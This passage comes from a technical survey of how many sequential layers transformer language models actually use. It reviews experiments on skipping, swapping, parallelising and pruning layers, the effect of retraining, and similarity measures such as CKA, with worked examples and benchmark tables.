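| Llama 2 7B | 32 (original) | 45.8% | 78.2% |
| | 27 | 46.3% | 77.8% |
| | 25 | 45.3% | 76.7% |
| | 24 | 40.8% | 75.8% |
| | 23 | 35.2% | 73.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 (original) | 56.1% | 75.6% |
| | 23 | 54.8% | 73.0% |
| | 22 | 46.9% | 71.9% |
| | 20 | 31.1% | 64.1% |

Running layers 14 to 27 of Llama 2 7B in parallel pairs lowered its MMLU score by half a point. Including layers 12 and 13 lowered it by another 4.5 points, and including layers 10 and 11 by 5.6 more, for a total drop of half the model's original margin over guessing. HellaSwag fell by only 4.5 points in total. By this measure, effective depth is the number of sequential layers a model needs to keep its performance, which González and colleagues put at 25 for Llama 2 7B and 23 for Llama 3.2 3B. It depends on the task and is much closer to nominal depth than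 the results of skipping single layers might suggest.

The estimate also assumes frozen weights. When the team briefly retrained the parallel layers of the 22-step Llama 3.2 3B, its MMLU score rose from 84% to 94% of the original model's score. Some of the drop therefore came from layers receiving unfamiliar inputs rather than from the model having too few sequential steps.

In the published version, González, Paliotta and colleagues (2026) report that parallel pairs let Llama 2 7B produce text 1.19 times as fast, with a 1.5% fall in average accuracy. To make good use of the hardware, their fast method runs the two attention sublayers side by side, adds their outputs and then runs both MLPs on the sum. The upper layer's MLP can therefore still use the lower layer's attention output. The benchmark results come from this method, whereas under the equation for parallel running the upper layer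 would receive nothing from the lower one.

### Layers that commute need not be copies

Two layers may do different jobs even if they can swap places. For example, if one layer marks a word as French and another marks it as plural, they can run in either order, but neither could replace the other.

*No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) separates the two properties. Interchange swaps the weights of two layers, so both still run, but in each other's place. Replacement copies one layer's weights over the other's, so one runs twice and the other is lost. Garcia measured how much each change altered the model's predictions, using the KL divergence between the old and new probabilities. In every model tested, interchange altered the predictions no more than replacement did.

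The gap between the replacement and interchange tests varied by model. In GPT-2 Medium, the tests agreed closely, and even replacement had little effect for 98 of the 276 pairs of layers. In Qwen3-8B, they disagreed about which layers were safe to remove, and removing the layers chosen by interchange did several times less damage than removing those chosen by replacement. In Llama 3.1 8B, the choice of test made no difference to the damage from removal. A claim that two layers are redundant is therefore hard to interpret unless it names the test used. Results also varied between prompts. For the most similar pair of layers in GPT-2 Medium, the divergence averaged 0.036 but reached 0.25 on the worst prompt.

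Sun and colleagues tested replacement on a larger scale by overwriting the middle layers of Llama 2 7B with copies of the central one. This harmed performance more than any other change they tried, including skipping the layers. The repeated updates pushed the residual stream away from anything the later layers had received in training. A model can thus tolerate reordering of its middle layers even though they perform different functions.

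Running a block of layers twice while keeping all the others in place is a gentler change. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* reports that repeating layers 18 to 22 of Qwen3-8B improved its accuracy on part of a harder version of MMLU. Sun and colleagues got no such improvement from repeating layers in Llama 2 7B.

### The argument from harmless removal

Results like these often support a conclusion about serial computation. Set out step by step, the argument is:

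1. A model can lose almost any single middle layer at little cost.
2. If a layer supplied a link that some chain of computation needed, losing that layer would be costly.
3. So most middle layers do not supply needed links.

The evidence supports premise 1 for average text, subject to the reservations about averages above. Premise 2 is false in general because a model can contain the same step in two places.

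A small network shows how. It answers the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and its stream holds four numbers: $d = 1$ if the text mentions Dallas, $k = 1$ if it asks for a capital, $t$ for "Texas" and $s$ for "say Austin". The last two start at zero. Layers A and B both compute

$$t \leftarrow t + \max(0,\; d - t)$$

and layers C and D, which follow them, both compute

$$s \leftarrow s + \max(0,\; t + k - 1 - s)$$

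Normalisation aside, a single MLP neuron can do each of these. Layer A writes "Texas", and layer B then finds it already there and adds nothing. Layer C writes "say Austin", and layer D adds nothing. The tests give:

| Change | $t$ | $s$ | Answers "Austin"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Skip any one layer | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Swap any two neighbours | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Run A beside B, then C beside D | 2 | 4 | Yes |
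| Skip A and B | 0 | 0 | No |
| Skip C and D | 1 | 0 | No |
| Run all four in parallel | 2 | 0 | No |

Every correct answer goes through two steps in order, but neither step depends on a particular layer, so no single skip or swap does any harm. The argument would wrongly imply that the network contains no needed links. Running layers in parallel gives a more accurate result here, since the network works with two layers in sequence and fails with one.

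Something similar happens in GPT-2 small. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined how the model continues the text "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads help to write "Mary". The model's margin in favour of the right name is originally 2.57, and removing all three heads changes it by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the main and backup heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from removing each group separately.

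Gong and colleagues also proved that a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component under any measure that tests one component at a time in the intact model. Skipping single layers is such a measure. In GPT-2 small, ranking attention heads by the effect of removing each one alone placed a real backup above another head 60% of the time (chance is 50%). Ranking them by how much that effect grew after the main heads were removed raised the figure to 94%. This shows that models contain backups, but because an attention head is much smaller than a layer, it doesn't show how many middle layers duplicate one another's work.

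Even if premise 2 held, one could not add up the results for single layers. Suppose that skipping any one layer preserves 95% of top predictions. If the losses were independent, skipping sixteen layers, half of Llama 2 7B, would preserve

$$0.95^{16} \approx 0.44$$

or 44%. At the lower end of the range that Lad and colleagues found, 72%, four layers would be enough to bring the figure down to 27%.

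The losses are probably not independent, because any small disturbance can change the top prediction when two continuations are almost equally likely. If every skip changed the same 5% of predictions, 95% would survive the loss of all sixteen layers, but if every skip changed a different 5%, only 20% would. With backup copies, the figure can fall to zero, as it does in the four-layer network. Narrowing this range requires removing many layers together, as pruning experiments do.

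### Self-repair

Backup heads are an example of self-repair, in which later components compensate for the loss of an earlier one. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the compensation comes from connections already active in the undamaged model, rather than from components that switch on only after the loss.

They gave four open models statements to judge as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. The team varied the signal from these core neurons on a scale $\lambda$, with 1 for the intact model, 0 for no signal and −1 for the signal of the opposite verdict. Between 1 and −1, the contribution of a later component $r$ roughly followed a straight line:

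$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

If $\gamma_r$ is negative, the component is a counterweight, which opposes the core signal less as that signal weakens. Suppose the core neurons add 2 to the margin for the right verdict and a counterweight subtracts 0.5. Removing the core signal also removes the counterweight's effect, so the margin falls by 1.5 instead of 2, even though no other component has switched on to compensate. Of the 81 later components that the core could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights.

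Ahmad and colleagues also tested heads in the GPT-2 circuit that completes "Mary". Seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed the line, all as counterweights, which is hard to reconcile with describing the backups as dormant. The difference matters for the argument from harmless removal because a dormant copy would mean that the model holds the same step twice. With a counterweight, the model holds the step once and partly opposes it, so removal makes the step look less important than it is. The evidence for counterweights in larger models comes from one task, measured at one token.

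In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that a layer's update tends to reverse part of the previous layer's update in five of seven open model families. When they scaled up the earlier update in Llama 3.1 8B, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer could instead restore some of what was missing, mostly in the early layers. They caution that removing a whole update puts the model in a state that never occurs in ordinary use.

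This kind of correction can make a skip harmless even when the next layer depends heavily on the one before. Take the extreme case, in which layer 2 fully reverses layer 1's update $u = F_1(h)$, so that $F_2(h + u) = F_2(h) - u$. Normally the pair produces

$$h + u + F_2(h) - u = h + F_2(h)$$

which is exactly what remains if layer 1 is absent. Run in parallel, the layers give $h + u + F_2(h)$, because layer 2 never receives the update it would have reversed. Skipping suggests that layer 1 does nothing, while parallel running exposes the dependence. Real layers reverse only part of each other's updates, but Patrawala and colleagues found that many of the strongest directions in an update do meet nearly complete reversal in the next layer.

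The tests can also make a layer look more important than it is. Suppose a neuron has the value 5 for true statements and 3 for false ones. Setting it to 4 removes the information. Setting it to 0 does too, but it also gives later layers a value far below what either kind of statement produces. Belrose and colleagues point out that a network may rely on a component's average value as a constant, even if the component carries no useful information about the input. Skipping a layer removes its average update too, so a drop in performance does not prove that the layer carried out a step that later layers build on.

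### How the response to skipping develops in training

If layers became more specialised during pretraining, skipping one should become more costly. Tao, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *Persistent Depth Ordering Amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining*, skipped each layer except the first and last at several points in the training of open models. They counted how often the top prediction changed:

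| Model | Early in training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 29.0% | 36.9% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 24.3% | 26.7% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 14.6% | 13.1% |

The Pythia figures are averages over six training runs, all of which moved in the same direction. In the wider comparison of five other models on general, mathematical and code text, skipping layers became more damaging in eight of the eleven combinations of model and text, the exceptions being the three for OLMo-2 7B. Training therefore does not consistently make models rely more, or less, on each layer.

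The ranking of layers changed more slowly than their individual effects on performance. The median rank correlation was 0.91 between neighbouring checkpoints and 0.68 between the first and last. Most of the change in these effects came from a few layers, often near the bottom of the stack.

Other effects of training appear in the same period. Garcia found that the gap between replacement and interchange grew over training in two Pythia models, as one would expect if layers came to do more distinct work without their order coming to matter equally more. The mutual correction that Patrawala and colleagues describe was absent from OLMo 7B after 5% of its training, visible by 21% and stronger later.

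Skipping a layer can become more harmful during training without later layers becoming more sensitive. In Pythia 160M, this happened because each layer added more to the residual stream. Tao and colleagues found that the missing update grew from 39% to 59% of the size of the stream, while the rest of the model reacted slightly less to disturbances of equal relative size at the end of training than near the beginning.

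## Pruning layers: what survives and what is lost

Layer pruning permanently deletes layers from a model, usually to reduce the computing resources needed to run it. Engineers typically delete many layers together and then retrain what remains.

Pruning gives another measure of effective depth. Take a benchmark $B$ and a tolerated loss $\varepsilon$, such as 5% of the score. Effective depth is then the smallest number of layers with which the model still keeps the other 95%:

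$$D(B,\varepsilon) = \min_{S}\,\big\{\,L-|S| \;:\; \mathrm{score}_B(S) \ge (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathrm{score}_B(\varnothing)\,\big\}$$

Here $S$ is the set of deleted layers and $\varnothing$ stands for the intact model. There are about 94 million ways to delete nine of the 36 layers in Qwen3-8B, so nobody computes this minimum exactly. Reported figures are upper bounds, because a better choice of layers to delete or more retraining might reduce the number of layers needed.

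### Scoring, deleting and retraining

Most methods follow the same steps:

1. Run some sample text, the calibration data, through the model and score the layers.
2. Delete the layers with the lowest scores and join up the rest.
3. Retrain the shortened model briefly. Some methods leave this out.
4. Test the result on benchmarks.

*ShortGPT* scores each layer by its Block Influence, which measures how far the layer turns the residual stream:

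$$\mathrm{BI}_l = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\frac{h_{l,t}\cdot h_{l+1,t}}{\lVert h_{l,t}\rVert\,\lVert h_{l+1,t}\rVert}\right]$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the stream entering layer $l$ at token $t$ and the stream leaving it. A layer that doesn't change the stream's direction scores 0.

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, scored whole blocks of $n$ neighbouring layers by angular distance:

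$$d(h_l, h_{l+n}) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{h_{l,T}\cdot h_{l+n,T}}{\lVert h_{l,T}\rVert\,\lVert h_{l+n,T}\rVert}\right)$$

They measured the distance only at the last token $T$ of each text, since only that token can draw on the whole text. They then averaged the distances over many texts and deleted the block with the smallest average.

Suppose the cosine across one layer is 0.98. The layer's Block Influence is then 0.02, and its angular distance is 0.064, a turn of 11.5 degrees. Ten consecutive layers like this could turn the stream by anywhere from 0 to 115 degrees, depending on whether their turns cancel or add up. Low scores for single layers therefore don't guarantee that the whole block is safe to delete.

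Gromov and colleagues called the retraining step "healing". They used QLoRA, which compresses the weights to 4 bits and trains small additional matrices on top, and they trained on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text. Llama 2's original training used about 2 trillion tokens, so healing added less than 0.02%.

### Half the layers of Llama 2 70B

Layer pruning became widely known in 2024, when Gromov and colleagues pruned seven open models with 32 to 80 layers and tested them on MMLU exam questions. Accuracy stayed nearly flat as they removed more layers, then fell abruptly to the level of guessing. The drop came after removing 45–55% of layers in the Llama 2 family, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Microsoft's Phi-2 and 20% in the first Qwen models.

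The smallest distances were mostly in the deeper layers, excluding the last one. This suggested a simpler method of deleting the deepest layers, except the last, without scoring them. It worked badly before healing but almost as well as the scored method afterwards. Gromov and colleagues concluded that either pretraining makes poor use of the deeper layers or the shallow layers hold most of the knowledge.

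Other tests of the same models had no flat region. After healing, the loss on ordinary web text rose steadily with the number of layers deleted. In Llama 2 70B, scores on GSM8K's mathematical word problems and on HellaSwag's everyday scenes fell with any amount of pruning. By the definition above with a small $\varepsilon$, the model's effective depth is at most 40 to 48 layers on MMLU, but these experiments do not show that it is below 80 on GSM8K.

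Gromov and colleagues suspected that the deeper layers matter for reasoning. To check whether answer length alone was the problem, they had the pruned models write out a chain of thought on MMLU, and accuracy again stayed fairly flat. This check is weak because the intact Llama 2 70B scored only about 43% in this format, against 69% without a chain of thought, so its accuracy had much less room to fall. HellaSwag also fits the reasoning explanation poorly, since it only requires choosing a plausible next sentence.

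### How the test changes the result

Pruning can severely damage a model while barely changing its score on a multiple-choice benchmark. When *ShortGPT* removed nine of the 32 layers of Llama 2 7B without retraining, MMLU fell only from 45.4% to 44.0%. HellaSwag fell from 71.3% to 53.0%, and the score on XSum, which asks for one-sentence summaries of news articles, fell from 19.4 to 0.7. Removing nine layers from a compressed version of the same model raised perplexity from 8.0 to 40.8 but did not lower the MMLU score.

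A pruned model can keep its multiple-choice score even if it can no longer write the answers, because benchmark software often just compares the probabilities the model gives to the options and counts the highest as its choice. Suppose pruning cuts the probabilities of A, B, C and D from 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.006, 0.002, 0.001 and 0.001, with the remaining 99% going to nonsense. The order of the options stays the same, so the score does too, although the model would almost never write the right letter.

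Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, tested this by scoring the same MMLU questions both ways. They removed one layer at a time from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. When they compared the probabilities of the answer options, only removing the earliest layers lowered accuracy much. When the models had to write their answers, removing middle or late layers also lowered accuracy substantially. This differs from the flat chain-of-thought result for Llama 2 70B, but the models are not the same size and had different scores before pruning.

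The same researchers argue that retrieval relies on shallow layers and reasoning on deeper ones. When Llama 3.1 8B had to find the value belonging to a key in a list, removing one of the first few layers lowered its accuracy by up to 80 percentage points, while removing a later one had almost no effect. On the GSM8K math problems, removing layer 6, 23 or 35 lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by more than 50 points.

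Song and colleagues scored retrieval by probabilities and GSM8K by written answers, so this comparison changes both the task and the scoring method. Their test on MathQA, a set of multiple-choice mathematics problems, partly separates the two. Removing an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B lowered the MathQA score by up to 6 points, and removing a layer nearer the middle caused smaller losses. Mathematics therefore seems to depend on more layers than retrieval does, but much of the difference between GSM8K and retrieval may come from the scoring. Layer 35 is also a special case because it is Qwen3-8B's last layer, directly below the output head.

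Removing layers harms long reasoning even more. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) used Block Influence to choose which layers to remove from Qwen3-8B. MMLU accuracy declined gradually, but accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, was near zero once a tenth of the layers were gone. With two or three layers removed, letting the model think for up to 8,192 tokens no longer helped much. A smaller reasoning model with one layer removed repeatedly wrote that 17 divides 83521 − 17. Fine-tuning on 1,000 or 10,000 worked solutions did not restore the benefit of longer thinking, though Wang and colleagues leave open whether large-scale retraining would.

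### Which layers look redundant

The calibration data and objective also matter. In *ShortGPT*, a layer's score depends only on how much it changes the direction of the residual stream, which suggests that redundancy is a fixed property of the layer. In *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) instead looked for the layers whose removal did the least harm to a chosen objective. They used two objectives, perplexity on web text and the margin by which the model scored right answers above wrong ones on common-sense questions.

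In three models with 8 billion parameters, the two objectives led to different deletions. Perplexity favoured an unbroken run of layers in the middle and later part of the stack, while the answer margin favoured layers scattered more widely. The results for Qwen3-8B, with the layers ranked by the harm from removing each one alone, are striking:

| Qwen3-8B, no retraining | Perplexity on web text | Average accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks |
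|---|---|---|
| Intact | 13.7 | 74.1% |
| Nine layers deleted to protect perplexity | 29.5 | 54.7% |
| Nine layers deleted to protect the answer margin | 17,983 | 53.3% |

Random guessing would score 37.5% on average. The model in the last row has lost almost all ability to predict text, but it chooses among the given options nearly as well as the model in the row above.

Even with the same objective, different search methods can select different layers to remove. Kim and colleagues compared seven methods, and for Qwen3-8B under the perplexity objective, no layer appeared in all seven selections. The methods agreed more on the two Llama models. When Garcia removed three layers from Qwen3-8B, choosing them by the similarity of their internal representations raised perplexity by 24.3%, while choosing layers whose positions could be swapped with little effect raised it by 10.2%.

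Kim and colleagues changed the objective and the text together, so their experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. They also used only one random seed, and the objective affected accuracy no more than the search method did. Still, their results suggest that anyone who calls a model's layers redundant should specify what they are redundant for.

### How much retraining brings back

Retraining should repair the damage that comes from layers receiving unfamiliar inputs. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, measured how far that repair goes on a modest budget. They deleted about a quarter of the layers from four models by Block Influence. The retraining data were roughly 90,000 responses written by each intact model, which worked better than the responses that came with the dataset. The table gives the share of the original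 score that each model kept, averaged over seven multiple-choice benchmarks and over four that require written answers (mathematics, two programming tests and summaries):

| Model | Multiple choice | Written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 63% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 86% | 46% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 42% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 81% | 47% |

Milder pruning does less damage. Llama kept 86% of its average score on written answers with two layers deleted, but the choice of layers still mattered a great deal. When the two layers came from the end of the stack instead, it kept 87% of its GSM8K score but only 4% of its score for summaries. One would expect the reverse if the last layers specialised in reasoning.

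Retraining Qwen on about ten times as much data raised its share of its original GSM8K score from 33% to 54%, but its summaries and one of the programming scores got worse, so the average almost didn't change. Shrestha and colleagues also retrained all the weights of three pruned models on solutions to GSM8K's own training problems. On GSM8K, Llama then reached 51.5% at best, compared with 79.3% for the intact model. Qwen reached 65.2%, compared with 89.4%, and Mistral 11.3%, compared with 46.1%.

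They regard this as a favourable setting because the training data match the test. But the same Llama model, with the same number of layers deleted, scored higher (60.1%) after retraining on general instructions, which took less compute. The 51.5% therefore can't be the limit of what a 24-layer version of Llama could learn.

To separate lost ability from errors that pile up over a long solution, Shrestha and colleagues gave Qwen problems like (7 + 5) − 6, whose answer is a single digit, and checked only whether that digit was the model's most probable next token:

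| Qwen 2.5 7B | Digit predicted directly | Answer written out freely |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 96% | 80% |
| Seven layers deleted | 37% | 22% |
| Seven layers deleted, then retrained | 74% | 59% |

Most of the damage was already there in the first token, before errors could accumulate.

Arithmetic explains only part of the loss on word problems, however, and most of the additional failures were failures of logic. An AI model sorted 100 wrong GSM8K answers from the intact Qwen and 100 from the retrained one. Faulty logic alone accounted for 67 and 66 of them, and faulty arithmetic alone for 14 and 23, an increase that Shrestha and colleagues stress. But the retrained model got about 71% of all problems wrong, compared with 11% for the intact one. Out of every 100 problems, errors of logic alone therefore rose from about 7 to 47, and errors of arithmetic alone from 1 or 2 to 16.

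The largest retraining effort examined was NVIDIA's Minitron, a version of Llama 3.1 8B with half its layers, retrained on about 94 billion tokens with the original model as teacher. After further fine-tuning, it kept 49% of the original's GSM8K score. NVIDIA reported stronger results after additional training on mathematics and code, which the public version did not receive.

### Three conclusions drawn from pruning

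People use pruning results to argue that the deleted weights are not needed for a benchmark, that the deleted layers add no serial step, and that a shallower model trained from scratch would do as well. The evidence for these claims differs a lot.

Pruning can provide good evidence that a model doesn't need certain weights for a certain benchmark. After pruning, Llama 2 70B could hardly have relearned the contents of MMLU from 328 million tokens of general web text, so the remaining layers must have held most of what it needed. The claim applies only to the benchmark and scoring method used.

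The evidence does not show that a deleted layer adds no serial step. Many exam questions test recall and may need only a short chain of steps, so a model could lose the ability to perform long ones and still pass. Retraining weakens the inference because the remaining layers can take over a step that a deleted layer performed. Even without retraining, self-repair and duplicate steps can hide the loss of a step.

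Failure after pruning is equally hard to interpret. Calculating (7 + 5) − 6 takes two operations in sequence, and the pruned Qwen still had 21 layers, which is surely enough. It probably failed because pruning removed or disrupted the weights that did the arithmetic, not because it had too few layers. The same could be true of failures on GSM8K, where the model also gets another pass through its layers with each token it writes.

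Whether a shallower model trained from scratch would match the original is a question about training, and pruning a finished model can't settle it. *Small LLMs* (2026) comes closest, by comparing models with half their layers deleted and models of the same reduced size trained from scratch:

| Half-depth model | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|
| Full model trained on 200 billion tokens, pruned, then retrained on 50 billion | 15.3 |
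| Trained from scratch on 50 billion tokens | 16.9 |
| Trained from scratch on 250 billion tokens | 14.8 |

For someone who already has the large model, pruning is the better use of the next 50 billion tokens. But for the same total number of tokens, training the small model from scratch gives a slightly better model and takes less compute. A pruned model may therefore perform worse than its depth allows. These figures compare two ways of making a half-depth model, and they don't show that half the depth is enough to match the full model.

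*Small LLMs* also casts doubt on *ShortGPT*'s suggestion that models have more redundancy in depth than in width. *ShortGPT* based this on results in which removing layers beat making every layer narrower, but its main comparison involved no retraining. When *Small LLMs* pruned models by 50% in each way and retrained them on 50 billion tokens, the narrower model did better, with a perplexity of 14.6 against 15.3 for the shallower one.

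## The size and similarity of layer updates

*ShortGPT* and similar pruning methods delete the layers that change the direction of the residual stream least. The layers' updates contain more information than this change in direction, and researchers can measure them during an ordinary forward pass of the full model.

Csordás and colleagues began their study of depth with measurements of this kind. They ran most of their experiments on Llama 3.1 70B, usually with ten random GSM8K problems, and repeated the main ones on the 8B and 405B versions and on three Qwen 3 models. They added the OLMo 2 family in the published version. They chose mathematics because earlier work had found it the most sensitive to changes in the layers. Ten problems are enough to reveal a strong average pattern, but not layers that matter only for rare inputs.

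### Writing, erasing and strengthening

The first measure is the length of a layer's update relative to the stream it is added to. The second is the cosine of the angle between the two:

$$r_l = \frac{\lVert a_l + m_l\rVert}{\lVert h_l\rVert} \qquad\qquad c_l = \frac{(a_l + m_l)\cdot h_l}{\lVert a_l + m_l\rVert\,\lVert h_l\rVert}$$

Csordás and colleagues averaged both measures over tokens. They also calculated them separately for each sublayer, comparing the attention output with $h_l$ and the MLP output with $h_l + a_l$.

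A cosine near zero between a layer's update and the stream can be read as the layer writing a new feature, a negative cosine as erasing features, and a positive one as strengthening features already there. Block Influence largely hides this difference. For an update half as long as the stream, Block Influence is 0.13 at a cosine of −0.3 and 0.08 at +0.3, although the first update slightly shortens the stream and the second lengthens it by a quarter.

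The reading works only if each layer does one thing at a time. Suppose the stream is $(1, 1, 0)$, where each number is the strength of one feature:

| Update | Cosine | Reading | What the update does |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0, 0, 1)$ | 0 | Writing | Writes the third feature |
| $(-1, 1, 0)$ | 0 | Writing | Erases the first feature and doubles the second |
| $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$ | 0.82 | Strengthening | Strengthens two features and writes the third |

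Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that new features don't show up in the cosine when a layer also erases or strengthens old ones. They add that models probably store many features in overlapping directions (superposition), so the intuition may not fully apply to real models.

### The change halfway up the stack

In Llama 3.1 70B, updates keep a fairly consistent relative size through the first half of the layers, then shrink sharply around the middle, especially those from attention. They grow again in the last few layers. The cosine starts near zero in the first layer, is mostly positive for a short stretch, and is then mostly negative for the rest of the first half. It turns positive around the middle, where the updates shrink, which on the reading above means the model switches from erasing to strengthening.

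Updates would shrink somewhat relative to the stream even without training, because the stream gets longer as they accumulate. The post *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* (2023) reports growth of about 4.5% per layer in GPT-2 XL. If 80 updates had equal lengths and unrelated directions, the 21st would be 22% as long as the stream it joined, and the 61st would be 13%. But that decline would be gradual, and the cosines would all stay near zero. The sharp drop and the change of sign must therefore come from training.

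The drop in size appears in fewer models than the change of sign. Llama 3.1 8B and 405B both show it, but in Qwen 3 the relative size of the updates is more stable, particularly in the 14B model. Qwen 3 32B is an exception, as its early layers contribute less than its late ones. The cosines follow a similar pattern in all the models tested.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, used the change of sign to measure effective depth. They averaged the cosines for attention, the MLP and the whole layer, and counted the layers before the average turned from negative to positive. In twelve models based on Qwen 2.5, tested on three benchmarks, this point fell 43–75% of the way through the layers. It can vary a lot between benchmarks for the same model. In the 28-layer Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it came after 12 layers on GSM8K but after 17 on the other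 two.

Counting only the layers before the change assumes that strengthening a feature doesn't really use a layer. This assumption is debatable because strengthening the right feature can change the model's answer. Relative size is also biased against late layers. For example, an early update might have length 5 when the stream has length 10, and a late update might have length 10 when the stream has length 100. The early update's $r_l$ is five times as large, but the late update adds twice as much to the final stream that the output head reads.

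### Comparing the states of different layers

Other researchers compare the residual stream at one layer with the stream at another. The usual tool is centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing neural networks. It measures whether two layers group inputs in the same way, so that texts with similar states at one layer also have similar states at the other. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the states at two layers, with one row per text and one column per dimension, and subtract each column's mean. Then

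$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. With a single column on each side, it is the squared correlation.

Rescaling all the states at a layer or rotating them doesn't change CKA. This is useful for comparing separately trained networks, in which the same feature may lie in different directions. It is a drawback within one residual stream, because later layers read particular directions, and a rotation that leaves CKA unchanged could change everything they receive.

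CKA also depends mainly on the directions in which states vary most. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, an older language model, starting with the directions in which states vary least. They had to delete 97% of the components before the difference measured by CKA exceeded that between two copies of BERT trained from different random starts. By then, a simple classifier that predicted a sentence's sentiment from the states had fallen from 80% to 63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

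Gahtan and colleagues built their effective depth, $D_{\mathrm{eff}}$, on CKA. They average the CKA between layers at each distance from one another and combine these averages in a weighted sum. Their formula simplifies to

$$D_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{L^2}{\sum_{i,j}\mathrm{CKA}(H_i,H_j)}$$

where $H_i$ holds the states after layer $i$. In other words, $D_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is 1 divided by the average CKA over all pairs of layers, counting each layer's pair with itself. It equals $L$ if the states at different layers are completely unrelated and 1 if they are all alike.

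A residual stream can't come close to $L$, even if every layer adds something entirely new. Suppose that all updates vary equally across texts, that no two are correlated and that the stream starts at zero. The state after layer $i$ is then the sum of $i$ updates, all of which are still present after a later layer $j$. The covariance between the two states is proportional to $i$, and their own covariances are proportional to $i$ and $j$, so

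$$\mathrm{CKA}(H_i,H_j) = \frac{i^2}{i\cdot j} = \frac{i}{j}$$

The average of $i/j$ over the $j-1$ earlier layers is $\tfrac12$, which gives

$$\sum_{i,j}\mathrm{CKA}(H_i,H_j) = L + 2\sum_{j=1}^{L}\frac{j-1}{2} = \frac{L(L+1)}{2}$$

$$D_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{2L}{L+1}$$

This is $64/33 = 1.94$ for 32 layers and 1.98 for 80 layers. With accumulation alone, the score therefore stays below 2, however many layers the model has.

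### Sixteen models

Gahtan and colleagues calculated $D_{\mathrm{eff}}$ for sixteen models on 10,000 passages of educational web text, averaging the states over the tokens of each passage. The table shows how far each score falls below $2L/(L+1)$. In the last column, they first scaled each token's state to length 1:

| Models | Layers | $D_{\mathrm{eff}}$ | Gap below $2L/(L+1)$ | Gap with equal token lengths |
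|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 (five sizes) | 24–64 | 1.08–1.34 | 32–44% | 43–45% |
| OLMo-2 (three sizes) | 16–40 | 1.12–1.18 | 40–41% | 40–41% |
| Pythia (five sizes) | 6–24 | 1.23–1.46 | 23–28% | 30–42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1.47 | 24% | 41% |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 1.54 | 21% | 42% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 2.30 | −18% | 34% |

The last column matters because models often give the first token an enormous state. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how this happens. In Llama 2 7B, the MLP of the second layer adds extreme values to a few dimensions at a few tokens, the residual stream carries them through the later layers, and the MLP of the second-to-last layer cancels them. The layers in between add values hundreds of times smaller in those dimensions, so their updates look negligible at these tokens, whatever they do in other dimensions.

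In Llama 3.1 8B, the first token's state is up to 310 times as long as a typical token's, enough to distort an average over a whole passage. Gahtan and colleagues tried three corrections: scaling all tokens to the same length, using only the second token, and removing the direction in which the passages varied most. All sixteen models, including Gemma 3 12B, scored below the reference value with either the scaling or the removal. When they used only the second token, the six-layer Pythia 70M was the only model that scored above it.

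To find out why the scores are so low, Gahtan and colleagues replaced the assumptions behind $2L/(L+1)$ with measured values. When they used the measured sizes of the updates, all sixteen models scored 17–77% below the new reference values, whether or not the calculation included the embedding that the stream starts from. When they also used the measured similarity between updates, all sixteen scored 3–89% above the reference values. The low scores therefore come largely from correlated updates. In the six models for which they report it, the average CKA between the updates of neighbouring layers ranged from 0.60 to 0.85.

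Layers with correlated updates may still do different work. Suppose one layer writes "Texas" and a later layer uses it to write "say Austin" in a different direction. If Texas appears in the sample only in questions about its capital, the two updates always occur together and their CKA is 1, even though the second is a new step that depends on the first. A low $D_{\mathrm{eff}}$ can therefore result from either serial steps or redundant layers.

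### Why a low score does not mean unused layers

The ratio of $D_{\mathrm{eff}}$ to the number of layers is 0.05 or less for every model in the study with at least 4 billion parameters. Gahtan and colleagues argue that this does not mean the other 95% of the depth is wasted, because 64 layers of uncorrelated updates would have a ratio of only 0.03.

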